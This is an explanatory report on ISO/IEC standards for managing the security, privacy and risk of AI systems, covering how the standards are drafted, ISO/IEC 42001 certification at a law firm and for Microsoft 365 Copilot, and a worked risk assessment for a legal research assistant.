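# ISO standards for the security and privacy of AI systems, and how they fit existing system requirements

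## How the ISO standards for AI, security and privacy are organised

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States, which nominate experts to write the standards in committees. Many organisations already use ISO/IEC 27001 to manage information security and ISO/IEC 27701 to manage their handling of personal data. In recent years, ISO and IEC have added standards on artificial intelligence (AI). ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages the AI it develops, supplies or uses. ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27091, still a final draft in October 2026, covers risks to privacy. None of these standards is law, but customers can require them in contracts and legislators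 can refer to them in laws.

### Who writes the standards

ISO and IEC develop information technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittees draft them. Subcommittee 27 (SC 27) covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. It dates from 1990 and has 55 participating national members, more than 2,000 registered experts and 257 publications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). SC 27's working group on management systems maintains ISO/IEC 27001, its group on security controls wrote 27090, and its group on identity and privacy is writing 27091.

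SC 42, the subcommittee for AI, is much younger. It first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and it both writes its own standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, and advises other committees whose work involves AI. ISO lists SC 27 and SC 42 as liaison committees of each other, which gives each access to the other's documents. The two still have to coordinate where their subjects overlap. SC 42 set up a temporary group for working with SC 27 in 2019 and has re-established it several times since. In February 2026 ISO/IEC registered an SC 42 project on removing identifying details from machine-learning data, a subject that could as easily have gone to the privacy group in SC 27. An organisation that wants to secure an AI system and protect the people in its data will therefore need to read texts from both committees.

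### From working draft to published standard

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the rulebook for committees, set out how a proposal becomes a published standard. The committee's participating members first vote on the proposal in a 12-week ballot. It needs a two-thirds majority and a handful of members willing to send experts. A working group then writes a working draft (WD). Next, members comment on the committee draft (CD), usually for eight weeks. All national bodies then vote over 12 weeks on the enquiry draft, which ISO calls the Draft International Standard (DIS). It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Committees may skip the committee draft, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes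 straight to publication.

Those voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. The committee spends the rest of the time writing the standard and answering comments, since it has to respond to every one it receives.

ISO/IEC 27090 took much longer than 38 weeks. *ISO/IEC CD 27090*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the start date as 15 September 2022. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft on 21 March 2024. The enquiry draft followed in April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) gave the German public until 9 July to respond. ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 12 March 2026, and the catalogue entry from ISO/IEC (2026) lists the publication date as 14 October 2026, four years and a month after the start. Under the current Directives, a project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one extension of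 up to 12 months. Counting from DIN's start date, 27090 took about 42 months to reach that stage.

Related standards have taken about as long. DIN's *Cybersecurity and Privacy* dates the start of work on 27091 to 3 February 2023, and ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 13 July 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 was somewhat quicker, taking 38 months from SC 42's approval of the project plan in October 2020 to publication in December 2023.

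ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a June 2026 post on a site run by the consultancy IsecT, objects that AI risks change daily while an ISO standard takes three years or more. The start date supports this, since work on 27090 began eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But drafting committees can add new material along the way. According to the same site's summary, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the published text covers prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in what a language model reads. The standard is probably more likely to fall behind after publication, because a first edition can stand for up to five years before its committee has to review it, although the committee may start a revision sooner.

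The long route also leads people to quote drafts, which can change before publication. The committee draft of 27090 dealt with "security threats and failures". By the enquiry stage the English title no longer mentioned failures, and the published standard deals with "threats and compromises". A final draft is much safer to rely on than earlier drafts because the rules allow no technical changes once it goes to the vote, although the text returns to the committee if the vote fails.

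### Requirements, guidance and products

A requirements standard contains provisions with the verb "shall", against which an auditor can check an organisation. A guidance standard recommends or explains. Certification, in which an independent body audits an organisation and issues a certificate, is possible only against a requirements standard, because an organisation does not have to follow recommendations. ISO and IEC divide management standards in the same way, into "Type A" (requirements) and "Type B" (guidance).

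Technical reports (TR) rank lower still, because the Directives do not allow them to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. ISO/IEC TR 27563, on security and privacy in AI use cases, is therefore only informative, even though its title includes "best practices".

Standards also differ in what they apply to. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security within a stated scope, not the products it sells. SC 27 has other standards for products, notably ISO/IEC 15408, which sets out criteria for evaluating the security of IT products. European committees are drafting another such standard, prEN 18282. According to the scope statement in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it is intended mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market and must meet product regulation. Certification is divided in the same way. DIN's *Privacy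 information management system per EN ISO/IEC 27701* describes separate certification models for the management system, under ISO/IEC 17021, and for particular operations on personal data, under ISO/IEC 17065.

### The common structure, and ISO/IEC 27001 as the familiar case

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to pursue stated objectives. ISO's requirements standards for such systems follow a harmonised structure, with identical clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions, and much identical text. A committee may add whatever its subject needs, but it must have exceptional reasons to deviate from the shared text and must report the deviation. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), follows this structure.

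The first three clauses hold the scope, references and definitions, and the duties begin at clause 4. They are easiest to follow as a cycle of plan, do, check and act:

- **Plan.** The organisation works out its circumstances, who has a stake in them and what the system will cover (clause 4). Top management adopts a policy and assigns roles (clause 5). The organisation then assesses risks and sets objectives (clause 6).
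- **Do.** It provides people, skills and documents (clause 7) and runs the processes it planned (clause 8).
- **Check.** It measures results and audits itself, and management reviews the findings (clause 9).
- **Act.** It corrects what went wrong, removes the causes (clause 10), and goes round again.

The objective of ISO/IEC 27001 is to protect information, and its best-known part is the list of controls in Annex A. A control is any technical or organisational measure that changes a risk. The 2022 edition lists 93, ranging from screening staff to managing access rights. An organisation assesses its risks, chooses the controls it needs to treat them, and compares its choice with Annex A to catch anything it has overlooked. It then records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies, which it leaves out, and why. For example, a company that writes no software might leave out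 the control on secure coding for that reason.

An organisation cannot claim conformity with ISO/IEC 27001 if it excludes any requirement of clauses 4 to 10 (ISO/IEC, 2022). For each Annex A control, however, the organisation decides whether it applies and justifies the decision, as the certification and training body PECB explains. Two certified companies can therefore run quite different sets of controls, and a customer has to see the Statement of Applicability to know which ones. An organisation may also add controls from other sources, as the certifier DQS points out. A company that starts using an AI assistant can therefore add a control against manipulated prompts to its existing Statement without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

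That existing Statement should by now follow the 2022 edition, because organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to it, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

### The family

The table gives the standards that matter most to an organisation deploying AI, as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Type | Date | Can an organisation using AI obtain certification? |
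|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Requirements | December 2023 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | AI system impact assessment | Guidance | 2025 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Requirements | 2025 | No; it applies to the certifiers |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing risk from AI | Guidance | 2023 | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terminology | Definitions | 2022 | No |
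| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Guidance | October 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Privacy protection in AI systems | Guidance | Final draft, July 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 27563 | Security and privacy in AI use cases | Technical report | 2023 | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security management system | Requirements | October 2022 (third edition) | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Privacy information management system | Requirements, with guidance | 2025 (second edition) | Yes |

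Only three of the ten standards lead to a certificate for the organisation, and all three are for management systems. 27090, which deals most directly with attacks on AI, and 27091, which deals most directly with personal data in AI, are guidance. An organisation that wants an auditor to examine those subjects therefore has to include them in the risk assessment and controls of a management system that can be certified.

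### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Some of those controls will be privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques that limit what anyone can learn about people from data or from computing on it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Privacy framework* (2024), or ISO/IEC 29100, defines a PET as a privacy control made up of technical measures, products or services. A PET protects privacy by removing or reducing personal data, which ISO calls personally identifiable information (PII), or by preventing unnecessary or unwanted processing of it, "all without losing the functionality of the ICT system". That last condition is demanding because several of the techniques below reduce accuracy or speed, and the definition doesn't specify how much of either a system can lose before it has lost functionality.

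The main kinds are:

- Anonymisation alters personal data irreversibly, so that nobody can identify the person any more.
- Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details with an alias, which someone who holds the key can trace back.
- Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise, so that a result hardly depends on whether any one person's data went in.
- Federated learning trains a shared model where the data already sit, and sends updates to the model instead of the records.
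- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties work out a joint result without showing one another their inputs.
- Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted throughout.
- Trusted execution environments use hardware to wall off a computation, so that even the operator of the machine should be unable to look inside.
- Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones.

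A few privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) have standards of their own. For secure multiparty computation, ISO lists two published parts and a third at the enquiry stage. Because a PET counts as a control, an organisation can enter it in a Statement of Applicability alongside controls such as locks and passwords. The entry records that the organisation uses the technique and why, but not how strong the protection has to be.

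### System requirements

That last step calls for a system requirement, which is a checkable statement of what a particular system must do or be. Engineers build and test the system from it. ISO/IEC 42001 uses "requirement" more broadly, for any "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". The "shall" provisions of a management standard are requirements on the organisation, for example to assess its risks, and do not describe the software.

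Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that stores their questions. The company carries out the risk assessment that the management standard requires and finds that the stored questions contain personal data about customers. As a control, it decides to limit how long it keeps the questions. Its engineers cannot build this until someone writes a specific requirement, such as that the assistant shall delete every stored question, including backups, within 30 days. Testers can then check the requirement by entering a marked question and searching for it on day 31.

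The 30-day figure had to come from the company, or from a law or contract that binds it. The Directives bar management system standards from including product specifications, test methods or performance levels, partly so that the same text can serve organisations of every size and sector. A guidance standard such as 27090 can give more technical detail by describing threats and countermeasures, but somebody still has to turn its advice into a figure and a test for each system.

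Organisations seem to have the same difficulty outside the ISO family. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and found detailed rules on the structure of risk assessments but too little operational guidance on carrying them out. Most of the documents are laws and codes, and the study compared texts rather than observing organisations, so the finding is only indirect evidence about ISO standards. In management system standards, though, the lack of guidance results from the drafting rules, so a better-written edition would not fix it.

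## A law firm adds an AI management system to its security system: ISO/IEC 42001

Clayton Utz, a large Australian law firm, announced on 9 June 2026 that it had gained certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Its information security management system had by then been certified to ISO/IEC 27001 for 11 years, so the firm already had working procedures for controlling documents, auditing itself and reporting to management when it built its AI management system. The security system protects information, but ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how an AI system's answers may affect clients, opponents and people who have never dealt with the firm.

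### What the firm did

Clayton Utz (2026) reports that its AI management system has formal governance structures, defined accountability for AI systems, and processes to identify and reduce harm from their use. The firm also has policies on acceptable use and mandatory training. Simon Newcomb, its head of AI, gives a commercial reason for the effort, saying that clients and insurers increasingly ask how the firm manages AI risks.

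Clayton Utz took its objectives from the Australian Government's AI ethics principles and adapted them to legal practice. Its published list has eight headings. Under reliability and safety, the firm undertakes to assess AI output independently and use its own judgement when giving advice. Under integrity, it ties its AI use to the professional conduct rules, which include duties to the courts. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) reports that the firm then derived action points, performance indicators and a governance framework from these principles. Under its policy, lawyers ground their queries in reliable sources, check citations, take responsibility for the output and tell colleagues when they have used AI.

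Very little of this detail comes from ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an AI policy and AI objectives, but an organisation chooses its own principles, and a rule about checking citations is the firm's own. Newcomb also told So that an external auditor had found the firm's governance "to operate at the highest levels of best practice". Certification can't support that claim, because it shows only that an organisation conforms to the standard. The announcement, the principles and the interview contain no risk criteria, error rates or Statement of Applicability, so outsiders can see the firm's aims and some of its rules, but not how much risk it accepts.

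Other law firms have also been certified. K&L Gates, a global firm, announced its certification earlier in 2026, and MinterEllison (2026), another Australian firm, followed in September. All three hold certificates to the 2023 edition, which is still current. Standards Australia (2024) adopted it as a national standard two months after publication, and the European standards body CEN approved it unchanged in March 2026.

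### Context, leadership and policy: clauses 4 and 5

An organisation starts by considering the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and determining its own role towards them (clause 4.1). Its role can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. ISO/IEC and EU law use the word "deployer" differently. Under EU law, a law firm that uses a purchased research tool is a deployer. The ISO/IEC list of roles attached to clause 4.1 puts "AI deployers" under AI producers, alongside developers and testers, and puts users under AI customers, so the law firm is probably an AI customer in ISO's terms. If it gives clients direct access to an AI tool, it probably becomes a provider as well and has more controls to consider.

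The organisation also looks at its surroundings, such as the law, regulators' decisions, contracts and competitors, and has to determine whether climate change is relevant. It then identifies its interested parties and their requirements, and decides which of those requirements it will address through the management system (clause 4.2). An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe themselves affected. For a law firm, that includes clients, insurers, courts, staff and the other side in a dispute. Finally, the organisation sets and documents the boundaries of the management system (clause 4.3).

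Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also assign responsibility and authority for making sure the system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. One person may do both. If a firm already has a security policy, its AI policy can be short, since it should refer to other policies where they are relevant.

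### Risk and impact: clause 6

The organisation sets risk criteria that must let it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then designs a risk assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. For each AI system, or group of similar systems, it identifies risks and works out the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies. It estimates the likelihood where that makes sense, then compares the result with its criteria.

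Risk treatment follows the same sequence as in ISO/IEC 27001, from choosing controls to producing the Statement of Applicability, but Annex A lists controls for AI. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. ISO/IEC 42001 also includes guidance on each control in Annex B, which is 25 pages long, compared with four for Annex A. The organisation has to consider this guidance but may decide to do something else.

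Clause 6.1.4 adds a second assessment, the AI system impact assessment, in which the organisation determines what the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of a system could do to individuals, groups and societies. This overlaps with the risk assessment, which already has to weigh consequences for individuals, and an organisation can use the results of one in the other. In the risk assessment, however, the organisation looks for whatever could help or hinder its own AI objectives, so a firm with no objective on fairness may never look for unfairness. Because the impact assessment starts with the people affected, the firm should be able to use it to identify harm that its objectives leave out.

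The rest of clause 6 covers the AI objectives themselves and the planning of changes to the management system.

### Running and checking the system: clauses 7 to 10

Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, summarises the remaining clauses from a data protection officer's point of view. Clause 7, on support, requires the organisation to provide resources, make sure that people working with AI are competent and keep evidence of it, tell staff about the AI policy, and plan its internal and external communication. Clayton Utz's mandatory training falls under this clause, although a record of attendance is weak evidence that a lawyer can spot a false citation.

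Under clause 8, the organisation carries out the risk assessments, risk treatments and impact assessments it designed under clause 6, and documents the results. Under clause 9, it monitors and measures how the system performs but, as Davies points out, decides for itself what to measure. The definition of performance covers the results of both the management system and the use of AI, so a firm could track the share of staff who finish their training, the share of AI answers with a wrong citation, or both. The citation figure is harder to collect but far more useful to a client. Clause 9's internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10's corrective action, work much as they do in ISO/IEC 27001.

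### Annex A, and the controls that fall on a deployer

Mohandas counts 38 controls in Annex A, under nine objectives numbered A.2 to A.10. The titles listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which relates the standard to a Singaporean testing framework, give the same total.

| Area | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 | 3 | AI policy, its fit with other policies, and its review |
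| A.3 | 2 | Roles, and a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing and people behind a system |
| A.5 | 4 | Impact assessment |
| A.6 | 9 | Life cycle, from design through testing to operation |
| A.7 | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data |
| A.8 | 4 | Information for users, authorities and other interested parties |
| A.9 | 3 | Responsible use |
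| A.10 | 3 | Division of responsibility with suppliers and customers |

A law firm that buys all its AI systems can probably leave out several controls in A.6 and A.7, because someone else designs the model and prepares the training data. But it can't safely leave out all of either area. A.6 also covers verification, deployment, operation and monitoring, which still concern the firm after the supplier has finished its own tests. Most of the firm's work as a deployer is in A.5, A.8, A.9 and A.10.

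ISOQAR, which sells certification, describes each control in plain English in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), written for companies preparing for certification. ISOQAR says the impact assessments under A.5 should record the system's intended use, possible misuse, good and bad effects, likely failures and how people oversee it. They should focus particularly on vulnerable groups, including children, older people and workers. A law firm's AI system may affect children if, for example, the firm uses it to summarise the documents in a school abuse claim.

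Under A.8, the organisation should tell users that they are dealing with AI, what the system is for and where its limits lie. It should also give users and outsiders a way to report adverse effects, be ready to notify people of incidents, and know what it must disclose to authorities. In a law firm, the users are usually lawyers rather than the people affected, and a client who receives advice may never see the tool. The control on user documentation (A.8.2) therefore gives that client little help, and the client depends on the controls on external reporting and incidents. Clayton Utz's transparency principle helps somewhat by committing the firm to engage openly with clients about its use of AI. The opposing party is owed less under this principle, which has the firm disclose its use of AI to courts and other stakeholders where it has an obligation to do so.

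A.9 is the area closest to daily work. The organisation decides who may approve a new AI tool and on what criteria, sets objectives for its use, and uses it only for the purpose the supplier documented. ISOQAR adds that trained people should review outputs and report problems, and that the organisation should keep event logs. If a supplier documents a tool as being for finding cases and lawyers start using it to estimate a client's chance of winning, the supplier's tests are weak evidence of how well it works for that purpose. The firm should either stop the new use or assess it separately.

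Under A.10, the organisation divides responsibilities with its suppliers and customers. According to Davies's summary, it also checks that suppliers' AI fits its own approach. Where the system handles personal data, the parties agree who decides why and how to use the data (the controller) and who only handles the data on the controller's behalf (the processor). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a table relating its AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table links plans for coping with failures in third-party AI to the supplier controls. This is sensible, because a firm needs a fallback if its only research tool goes down.

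The same table links the safe retirement of AI systems only to the guidance on operation and monitoring, and none of the 38 titles mentions retirement. A deployer should probably add its own control for what happens to stored queries, and to work that depends on the tool, when a contract ends.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 system already provides

The two standards share a structure, so a certified firm can reuse much of its existing system. Document control (clause 7.5), internal audit (9.2), management review (9.3) and corrective action (10.2) need only small changes. The firm adds AI documents to the existing register, AI topics to the audit programme and AI results to the management review agenda. ISO/IEC expressly allow a combined audit of two or more disciplines, so one team can examine both systems if it has the competence. ISOQAR notes that an organisation can handle AI incidents through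 its general incident process, provided it also deals with those specific to AI, such as a privacy breach in training data. Clayton Utz describes its security controls as covering the whole firm, so an AI tool in any office falls within the existing system.

The firm needs to add risk criteria for wrong, biased or misleading output. Information security means preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If an AI research assistant invents a court decision, no one has stolen anything or altered a record, and the service is running normally. A security manager could stretch "integrity" to cover the invented case, but most security scales measure the effects of leaks, tampering and outages, so they would help little in deciding how serious a false citation is. The firm will need lawyers as well as security staff to apply the new criteria.

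The firm also needs to extend its supplier contracts. A contract written with ISO/IEC 27001 in mind should already cover protecting the firm's data and reporting breaches. The firm will also want to know whether an AI supplier trains models on the firm's queries, how it tested the system, and when it plans to replace the underlying model. The replacement date matters because a new model can change the system's answers even if the security arrangements stay the same.

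Assessing harm to people outside the organisation is the largest new task. Firms that handle personal data may have a partial model in the data protection impact assessment, and Davies expects organisations to benefit from integrating the two. That would save effort, but the AI assessment has to cover more than personal data. A company that loses a case because of a false citation is seriously harmed even if the research tool processed no personal data.

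The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 expects organisations to concentrate on features unique to AI and to integrate the new system with their existing processes, so a firm that writes a second set of document control procedures has probably misread the standard.

### Guidance from ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005

Two guidance standards help with the assessments.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, covers AI risk management. It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and is hard to understand without it. Many of its clauses only refer the reader to ISO 31000, and it adds nothing about AI to three of the eight general principles. What it does add is practical. ISO and IEC advise organisations to keep a documented inventory of where they develop or use AI, which a law firm may find hard to complete if staff use AI features that suppliers have added to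 ordinary office software. They recommend checking whether the use of AI affects the organisation's ability to meet its contracts, and warn that staff who rely on AI for decisions may lose skills. They also suggest comparing a new AI system with the one it replaces, which is fair for legal research because human researchers also miss cases.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, does the same for impact. The first half covers when to assess, who does it, who approves the result and how to review it later. The second half covers the document, with headings for intended and unintended uses, data, models, the place and language of deployment, the people affected, benefits and harms, and measures in response. The standard also has annexes on using it with ISO/IEC 42001 and on aligning it with other assessments,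 and a seven-page example template.

ISO/IEC 42005 appeared 17 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the first organisations to obtain certification had to design their impact assessments without it. Clayton Utz could use it, because an identical Australian edition came out in September 2025, nine months before the firm announced its certificate. The guidance still leaves the main judgement to the organisation, which sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and scales of impact under clause 5.7.

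Some of the headings will also be hard for a buyer to complete. A law firm can describe its lawyers, clients and intended uses itself, but it needs the supplier to explain how it developed the model. The firm will have the most leverage to get that information before it signs the contract.

### An example: a legal research assistant

Suppose a law firm buys an AI assistant that answers questions about Australian law and cites supporting cases. The firm, the supplier and all the figures in this example are invented.

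The firm enters the assistant in its inventory, records itself as a customer and the vendor as the provider, and defines the intended use as finding and summarising Australian law for its own lawyers. It identifies several risks. The assistant may cite a case that doesn't exist or doesn't support the point. Lawyers may paste confidential material into a query. Junior lawyers may lose their research skills. The vendor may change the model without warning.

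The first risk has occurred in practice. According to So, a judge had criticised Pinsent Masons, a global firm, a month earlier over AI hallucinations in court filings. A junior lawyer had drafted the filings, and neither the partner nor the solicitor had reviewed them. Our invented firm decides to accept no more than one false citation every two years in its court filings.

To estimate the likelihood, the firm asks the assistant 200 questions to which it knows the answers. Four answers contain a false citation, a rate of 2%. The firm's lawyers ask about 500 questions a week, so it should expect about ten such answers a week. But four errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.5% and 5%, or between three and 25 such answers a week. Clause 6.1.2 requires repeated assessments to give comparable results, so the firm may need a larger test.

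**Impact.** The firm then considers who could be harmed, using the headings of ISO/IEC 42005. A client could lose a case or pay for bad advice. An opponent could waste time and money searching for a judgment that doesn't exist, and the court would waste time too. A person named in a query, such as an employee in a workplace dispute, could have sensitive details sent to a supplier they have never heard of. Clients may get worse answers in areas of law with few published decisions. The benefits are faster research and, if the firm passes on the saving, lower fees. Foreseeable misuse includes asking about foreign law and copying a summary straight into a letter of advice.

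A security risk assessment would hardly cover the people in this list, apart from the employee whose details might leak. The opponent is the clearest example, because the firm has no contract with them and its lawyers act against their interests.

**Treatment.** The firm first requires lawyers to open and read every case they cite. If they catch 95% of the errors, 26 false citations a year still get through. About a fifth of the questions feed into court documents, so about five of those citations end up there. A partner then checks the court documents and catches four of the five. That leaves one a year, which is twice what the firm will accept. Even that figure assumes partners check as carefully as they would if no one had checked before them.

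So the firm adds a system requirement that the assistant shall display a citation only if it links to a judgment of that name in the firm's case-law database. Testers can check this by repeating the 200 questions and opening every link. In the first test, three of the four errors were cases that didn't exist, and the link requirement prevents that kind of error. At best this cuts the remaining risk to one false citation in court documents every four years. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the requirement doesn't prevent citations of real cases that don't support the point, which are harder for lawyers to spot than invented ones. Management has to decide whether the remaining risk meets the criterion and, if it does, approve the risk and the plan.

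**Statement of Applicability.** The firm enters its decisions. ISO/IEC allow an organisation to justify leaving out a control for one system while applying it to others, which suits a firm that buys some tools and builds others. These are some of the entries for the assistant:

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Assessing impact on individuals and groups | Apply | False citations and leaked queries can harm clients, opponents and people named in a case |
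| A.6.1.3 Processes for trustworthy design and development | Leave out | The supplier designs the system; the firm will reconsider if it adapts the model |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Apply | The model may change; the firm repeats its test every quarter and after each update |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Apply | A client needs to know if a false citation has affected its advice |
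| A.9.4 Intended use | Apply | The firm has tested the assistant on Australian law only |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Apply | The contract bans training on the firm's queries and requires notice of a new model |
| Firm's own control: reading every cited case | Add | Annex A contains nothing this specific |

According to a note in the definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the Statement of Applicability must reflect all the risks the organisation has identified, as well as the controls it has established for them. For example, an auditor should be able to start from the entry on suppliers, trace it to the risk that a supplier changes its model without notice, and then ask to see the contract clause that addresses that risk.

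### The lack of a performance threshold

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set criteria and apply them, but contains no error rate or other minimum that an AI system has to reach. The firm in the example would therefore also have conformed if it had decided to accept 20 false citations a year. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and warns that it won't suit organisations looking for a ready-made set of rules. According to ISOQAR, the guidance in Annex B covers release criteria, minimum performance levels and measures such as error rates, but leaves the values to the organisation and its experts.

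The usual reply is that one text has to fit every organisation, which is partly why ISO's drafting rules exclude performance levels. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to both a music recommender and a tool that reads X-rays. A 2% error rate would be excellent for the recommender but might be alarming for the X-ray tool. A single required error rate would be either trivial or impossible for most users to meet, and would soon be out of date.

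That reply explains why the standard sets no universal threshold, but it doesn't show that organisations will choose good thresholds themselves. A firm that sells AI-assisted work benefits from setting criteria it can meet, and the managers who approve the remaining risk may also want the tool in use soon. An auditor can object if the firm has no criteria, ignores them, or gets a different result each time it assesses the same system. The auditor would find it much harder to object that the criteria are too lax, because the standard provides no benchmark for them.

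Outside rules can supply some of what is missing. The AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which for lawyers include their existing professional duties. A firm that planned for 20 false citations a year in court documents would struggle to reconcile that with its duty to the court, even if its risk criteria allowed them. Clients can also add requirements by contract. Clause 4.2 lets the firm choose which of its interested parties' requirements it addresses through the management system, so a client who cares about accuracy would do well to ask for the firm's criteria and test results, and to write an accuracy figure into the terms of engagement.

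## What a certificate shows: Microsoft 365 Copilot and ISO/IEC 42001

Microsoft announced on 25 March 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, and the certification also covers Copilot Chat, where users ask it questions. Unlike a law firm's certificate, which concerns how the firm manages its own use of AI, Microsoft's concerns a product it sells, and many customers will take it as a reason to trust that product. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) offers them something narrower, "additional assurance" that Microsoft applies its own Responsible AI Standard when it manages risk.

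### Who checks the certifier

Certification bodies audit companies, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. ISO itself doesn't inspect companies or award certificates, as the think tank CEPA points out. Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service (IAS), certified Copilot. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, so a certificate issued under one body's mark should count in other countries. PECB explains that the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) coordinated this until it merged into a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, in January 2026.

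IAS (2023) expects a certifier to have audited itself, held a management review and approved at least one auditor for each technical area it applies for. IAS assessors also visit its offices and watch its auditors at work. The certifier must already have at least one certified customer in each area, so it issues its first certificate in an area before it is accredited there. A buyer using a new certifier should therefore ask whether its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 in particular.

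According to CEPA, the UK's accreditation service did not approve a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 under its own scheme until January 2026, two years after the standard came out. The first was the British Standards Institution.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

All certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, because their auditors need specialised knowledge and clear rules (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, four months after Copilot's first certificate, so Mastermind can't have used the published text in that audit.

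The final draft from ISO (2025) requires a certifier's staff to know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. The audit team must also know the kind of AI involved, such as language processing or image recognition. One person may not know all of this, so the draft allows the certifier to assemble a team.

The same draft bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars them from carrying out a client's internal audits, whatever those audits are called. They may teach public courses with generic content, and they may point out possible improvements during an audit, provided they don't recommend a particular solution.

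Before Copilot was certified, the consultancy EY assessed it against ISO/IEC 42001 and, by its own account, worked with Microsoft on improving its practices. In that account, EY calls itself Microsoft's "long-time adviser and alliance partner". Such help is legitimate, but under the draft's rules a firm that gave it could not also have issued the certificate. When Microsoft cites EY's "rigorous" assessment, customers should treat it as the view of a paid adviser.

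### The audit, step by step

The certifier and the client first agree on the scope, and the certifier calculates how long the audit must be. The published edition from ISO (2025) makes the annex on audit time binding and follows it with nine pages of worked examples. NSAI, the Irish standards authority and a certifier, starts from the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle and adjusts for factors such as a regulated sector. A shared method for calculating audit time makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering very short audits.

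In stage 1 the auditors mainly read documents. They check that the AI policy, risk criteria, impact assessments and Statement of Applicability exist and make sense together, and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they check whether people do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick a feature that Microsoft recently released, ask for its impact assessment, check who approved the assessment and when, and interview the engineers who had to act on it.

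Auditors can't check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a supplier has 100 AI features and skipped the impact assessment for five of them. An auditor who picks ten features at random has a 58% chance of missing all five. Checking 30 lowers that chance to 16% but takes much longer. Real auditors do better than random sampling when they go straight to the riskiest features, and worse when the supplier steers them to its best work.

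When auditors find that the organisation has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works, and the organisation must correct it before it can be certified. For a minor one, such as a single missing training record, a credible plan to correct it is usually enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to certify. After that, NSAI typically carries out a surveillance audit every year and a full renewal every three years, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate in between.

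Copilot went through its second audit in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement in either audit. Microsoft calls the second audit a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the usual three-year cycle better. A customer should find out which it was, because a surveillance audit need not cover the whole management system.

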